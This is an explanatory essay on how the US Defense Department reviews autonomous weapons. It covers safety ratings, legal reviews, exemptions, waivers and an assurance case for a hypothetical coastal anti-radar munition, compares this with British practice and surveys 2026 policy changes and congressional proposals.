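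Any hazard that could kill someone belongs to the highest of the four severity classes. An appendix to the standard suggests numbers for the probability levels, which give these ratings for a deadly hazard:

| Chance over the life of one weapon | Rating | Who can accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between one in a million and one in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
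| Below one in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

Each munition's operational life is a single mission. A 2% chance of a deadly wrong attack on that mission would be rated a high risk. To lower the rating to serious by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 missions without an error, and to lower it to medium they would need about three million. In practice, they would have to rely heavily on analysis and judgement.

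The middle band, "serious", is also very wide. It includes both a one-in-a-million chance that a munition makes a wrong attack and a chance just under one in 1,000. If forces used a stock of 10,000 munitions, the lower chance would mean an average of 0.01 wrong attacks and the higher one about ten.

A high rating moves the decision to a more senior official, who needs the agreement of someone representing the troops who will use the weapon, but it does not stop the programme. The directive also sets no numerical limit on wrong attacks, so no rating or error count automatically keeps the munition out of service.

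The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, from most to least preferred: designing out the hazard, altering the design, adding safety devices, giving warnings, and relying on procedures and training. If civilian radars share a signal in the library, removing that signal would therefore be better than ordering crews to stay away from airports. The directive's sentence on non-targets does not rank these measures, so a strict plan could make up for a weak design.

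The standard puts software in its most critical class if it can cause a deadly accident and no one can reliably intervene. Engineers must analyse the software's requirements, structure and code, and test it in depth for safety. This works well for the munition's signal library, which they can read line by line, but less well for learned image recognition, because the errors may lie in millions of learned weights even when the code is faultless.

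### What the lawyers check

The United States has reviewed the legality of new weapons since the 1970s. Its lawyers ask whether the intended use would cause needless suffering, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and whether the law specifically bans it.

The munition would probably pass legal review. It attacks one object at a time, no treaty prohibits it, and forces could lawfully use it against a warship's radar far from other shipping. The lawyers can advise on limits to its use. A favourable review does not make any particular attack lawful or show that attacks on the wrong targets will be rare.

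Officials complete a preliminary review before development and a full review before fielding. The Department of Defense also requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous weapon, which matters for weapons whose software changes often.

### Two approvals with different questions

Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, when the munition may exist only as drawings and a few prototypes, so the three officials largely review what its developers intend. They check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to its limits on time and area, accounts for non-targets and minimises failures. They also check the test plans, the plans for following the Pentagon's AI principles and the preliminary legal review. All three must approve the weapon. If any of them does not, the directive's flow chart has only the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

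Years may pass before the munition is ready to field. By then the officials need evidence that crews can operate it lawfully, that its displays are understandable and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A working group that includes lawyers and testers advises them.

The fielding list does not include the requirement to account for risks to non-targets, and its closest item is the one on testing. The requirement may be missing because officials judge the design first and the results later, so they would consider non-targets again when they review the tests.

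The change of wording still leaves gaps. Read literally, the fielding item requires testers to have assessed the weapon's performance, but doesn't require that it performed well. Another item requires safety features that minimise failures, which the glossary ties to an "acceptable" level of unintended engagements. Poor results should therefore count against the munition, but officials would conclude this from a definition rather than by asking directly about non-targets.

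The plan of use may also have changed since the first approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its environment or target set is substantially different, but the department does not define "substantially". The working group can advise a service that asks.

Officials may never have to apply the sentence on non-targets to some weapons. The department requires both reviews for a weapon that it will both develop and field, which suggests that a munition bought ready-made from a company or an ally would need only the second. Sensible officials would probably still ask what else the munition might hit, but repeating the sentence in the fielding list would require them to.

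### After fielding

Before approving a weapon for fielding, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, the data and how forces use it. For the coastal munition, one such change would be a neutral navy buying the same radar as the enemy.

It is unclear how reliably this monitoring happens. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage,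 so the answers do not give a failure rate for autonomous weapons. They do show that even when monitoring is required, the officials in charge may not know whether anyone will do it.

### Exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
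- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second exemption would cover a Patriot battery or a Phalanx gun in its usual role. It makes sense because these weapons have narrow tasks, an operator nearby and very little time to react. But they also account for the best-documented attacks by automated weapons on the wrong targets, including the shooting down of the Tornado in 2003 and of an American aircraft by the *Yūgiri* in 1996. The exemption applies to attacks on equipment, which includes friendly aircraft with crews aboard.

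An exempt weapon avoids the list that contains the sentence on non-targets, but it still needs testing, hazard analysis and legal review, and officials are supposed to document why it is exempt. The first exemption also depends on how designers intend the weapon to work. Just Security's example of the Altius drones shows how a weapon with autonomous abilities can serve in a semi-autonomous role. Combatant commanders need senior officials' approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

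In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved in the two approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The department does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the need for the senior approvals but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

The AGORA text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The waiver does not need Congress's approval, and forces could use the weapon before the notice arrives. The duty also covers waivers under any successor to the directive, but if a new directive dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers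 to report.

### What is public

The Pentagon has published no list of the weapons that senior officials have approved, refused or exempted. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Michael Horowitz, who then headed the responsible policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

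Congress receives periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 defence act added legal reviews to those reports. Committee members may therefore know whether the approval process has ever stopped a weapon, but the public does not. The clearest known refusal, the Pentagon's decision not to field the LOCAAS, came before the directive.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a list of approved target types. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less. It would still indicate whether the review is a formality, though zero refusals could also mean that services withdraw weak proposals before anyone rejects them.

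### An assurance case for the coastal munition

The officials must combine a hazard analysis, a legal opinion, trial results and a plan of use into one judgement. An assurance case sets out that judgement as a structured argument that a weapon is acceptably safe for a stated use, and backs it with evidence. The directive does not require one. For the coastal munition, the main claim might be that it makes at most one wrong attack in 1,000 missions of up to 40 minutes in an approved area.

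| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: it wrongly selects at most one in 200 of the other radars it examines | 598 independent trials on non-target radars, with no errors | The trials may omit radars used on this coast |
| Area: it meets on average no more than two other radars per mission, none of the enemy's model | Shipping records, intercepted signals, and a proof that the software cannot attack outside the boundary | A ship may arrive after the survey |
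| Abort: the munition or its operator breaks off at least 90% of wrong attacks | 29 staged wrong attacks, all broken off | The second check may repeat the first one's error |
| Testing: the results apply to the munition that forces will use | Independent testers, the same software version, trials on similar coasts | The software or the enemy may have changed |

Multiplying the rates in the first three sub-claims gives 2 × 1/200 × 1/10, or one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, which only just meets the main claim. The trials support each of the two tested rates with 95% confidence, so the officials can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

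The weakest evidence is about what else may be in the search area. Suppose that on one mission in 50, a neutral frigate carrying the enemy's model of radar enters the area, and that the munition is as likely to find the frigate first as its real target. That adds ten wrong attacks per 1,000 missions, bringing the total to about eleven. Further trials would not reduce this risk, because the munition has recognised the signal correctly. An automatic abort that rechecks the signal would not stop the attack for the same reason.

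Knowing the frigate's position on the day would help, but officials in Washington cannot know it years ahead, so the argument is incomplete until someone plans a mission. They can approve the munition only on condition that commanders check for such ships before each launch, and during the flight if the data link holds.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a method that could help people find such weak points. Developers would list every autonomous capability in a weapon, with its intended uses, type of programming, known risks and the outside systems it depends on. They would then record what could go wrong at each stage from research to deployment, and who was responsible.

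For the munition, one entry would cover signal matching and another would cover navigation. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one part can spread to others in ways that are hard to trace, so developers also have to record how capabilities interact. Their list would be a good source of doubts for an assurance case, but it would not replace the case, because listing risks does not measure their combined size or establish whether they are acceptable.

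### Whether such cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

A British accident supports her argument. In 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

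Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a fault in how people write and review them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research software safety, want authors to write down the strongest reasons for doubting each claim, then answer them or show that they remain unanswered. Haddon-Cave also recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

The reply seems right, though incomplete, because the alternatives are also open to the bias. An official working through seven items can look for reasons to tick each one, and nobody then has to consider the items together. In the munition's case, an author who believed in the design would probably emphasise the 598 clean trials, while an opponent told to defeat the argument would ask who else uses that radar. But the opponent needs time, expertise and a career that does not depend on the programme. Little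 evidence exists on whether assurance cases reduce accidents compared with other methods, as Leveson also pointed out.

### British practice

Britain has long made safety cases part of buying military equipment. The Ministry of Defence's safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-56, calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British safety policy generally expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would require sacrifices grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The American directive aims only for acceptable levels of risk, so a developer who had reached them would not clearly have to make another cheap improvement.

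The British rule is stricter in principle, but it comes from workplace safety law, and safety engineers have mostly applied it to crews, other personnel and the public. Copying its wording would not be enough to extend it to a civilian lorry near an enemy launcher.

After the Nimrod report, the ministry also created a separate military aviation regulator and made named officers personally accountable for risks to life. The ministry's 2024 AI rules, JSP 936, require parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Britain must review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, while the United States does so under its own policy. British policy also opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that is open to interpretation, much like "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the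 American policy. Britain does not publish its legal reviews of individual weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which country's process stops more weapons.

### The directive that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September. Three months after that deadline, there were no reports that the Pentagon had issued one, even privately.

Officials may have changed the directive without publishing the new text. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, as NDTV reported. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress might learn of a new version before the public does. Until a text is published, nobody outside the government can say whether officials have kept the sentence on non-targets, moved it to the fielding list or removed it.

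The memorandum gives few clues. The White House wants AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system, for example, performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A munition required to attack a certain model of radar would meet that definition even when it attacked the neutral frigate. The other three qualities would help people shape, monitor and correct the munition, but none would require anyone to ask what else it might hit. The memorandum mentions operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as a benefit of AI, not as a condition for approval. It also calls for a yearly review of the directive, so the sentence could change again even if it survives this revision.

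The directive's critics disagree about what the new text should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone or missile does the damage. The directive currently excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so a network's software could do most of the target selection while officials reviewed only the munition. The CSIS proposal would close that gap, but officials would still have to decide which of the Pentagon's many data tools come close enough to choosing targets to count as weapon systems.

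### A new command and faster approvals

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered work on drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin work by 1 October. According to the National Law Review, the planning team is also to try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A president can create such a command without a new law, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need one.

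These plans do not cancel the senior review, which applies to every part of the department, but they could affect how independent the evidence is. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the weapon's users may understand its use better and report sooner, but their commander would also be responsible for fielding such weapons quickly. Meanwhile, the central testing office has lost about half its staff.

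Approvals have already become faster for defences against drones. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo requiring lawyers to complete reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and they should issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through the task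 force's legal adviser.

Many of these defences would be exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them and they protect a base against sudden attacks. For those, the main checks outside testing are the safety and legal reviews, which the memo speeds up. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the memo does not change the rules for using these weapons or authorise compromises on public safety.

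### The case for speed and the case against it

People can also die because an approval comes too late. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the task force saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". If the enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a defence that takes months to approve may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Slow approvals can also harm people and objects that aren't targets, because faulty software stays in use until the corrected version is approved.

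Whether to delay a weapon for further review depends partly on how likely the review is to find a fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every 200 days, and a new automated gun would stop these attacks. During a 60-day review, the base would suffer an average of 0.3 attacks that the gun would have stopped. Suppose also that 100 friendly aircraft pass the base each day, and that an undiscovered fault would make the gun fire on one in 20,000 of them, roughly the Patriot's record in Iraq. The gun would then fire on one friendly aircraft every 200 days, or about 1.8 a year. A review with a 10% chance of finding and correcting the fault would save an average of 0.18 aircraft in the first year, and one with a 50% chance would save 0.9.

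Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how often reviews find serious faults, and on how the harm from a drone attack compares with the harm from a downed aircraft. The Pentagon has published no figures on how often reviews find such faults, so officials can call almost any review necessary or wasteful.

Some of the delay produces no evidence, and cutting it is a clear gain. A file may wait weeks for a signature, or two services may repeat the same test on the same weapon in similar surroundings. The 10-day limit on legal reviews does not shorten the trials, because it starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. Interim approvals can also be cautious if they restrict use to a few copies of the weapon in one quiet place.

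Officials facing an uncertain 60% case may find it safer for themselves to approve. Those who refuse have to explain themselves and report to an organisation whose job is to field these defences, whereas the published accounts of the memo mention no similar duty for those who approve. It is also easy to apply a prior approval to a use it doesn't fit, because a gun that is safe at a desert outpost may be dangerous beside a busy airport. The rule against repeated reviews protects aircraft there only if officials treat the airport as a different use.

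Quick approval is easier to justify for a supervised gun that protects a base under attack than for the coastal munition, which searches for 40 minutes and could probably wait for another month of trials. Applying the counter-drone rules to both would make weapons like the munition riskier for much less benefit.

### Proposals in Congress

The Pentagon wrote its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year that would put the review process into law. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have ways for people to intervene, and to record the data and logic used to select targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

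The records may be most useful for protecting non-targets, because they could supply the missing count of objects that a weapon examined and correctly did not attack. But the draft relies on the central testing office to judge whether weapons work as expected, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive and take many of the same issues into account. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law, and he does not indicate in his summary whether that text includes the sentence on non-targets. Even if the provisions fail this year, they may return. They largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027 after the Democrats' victory in November's elections, according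 to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
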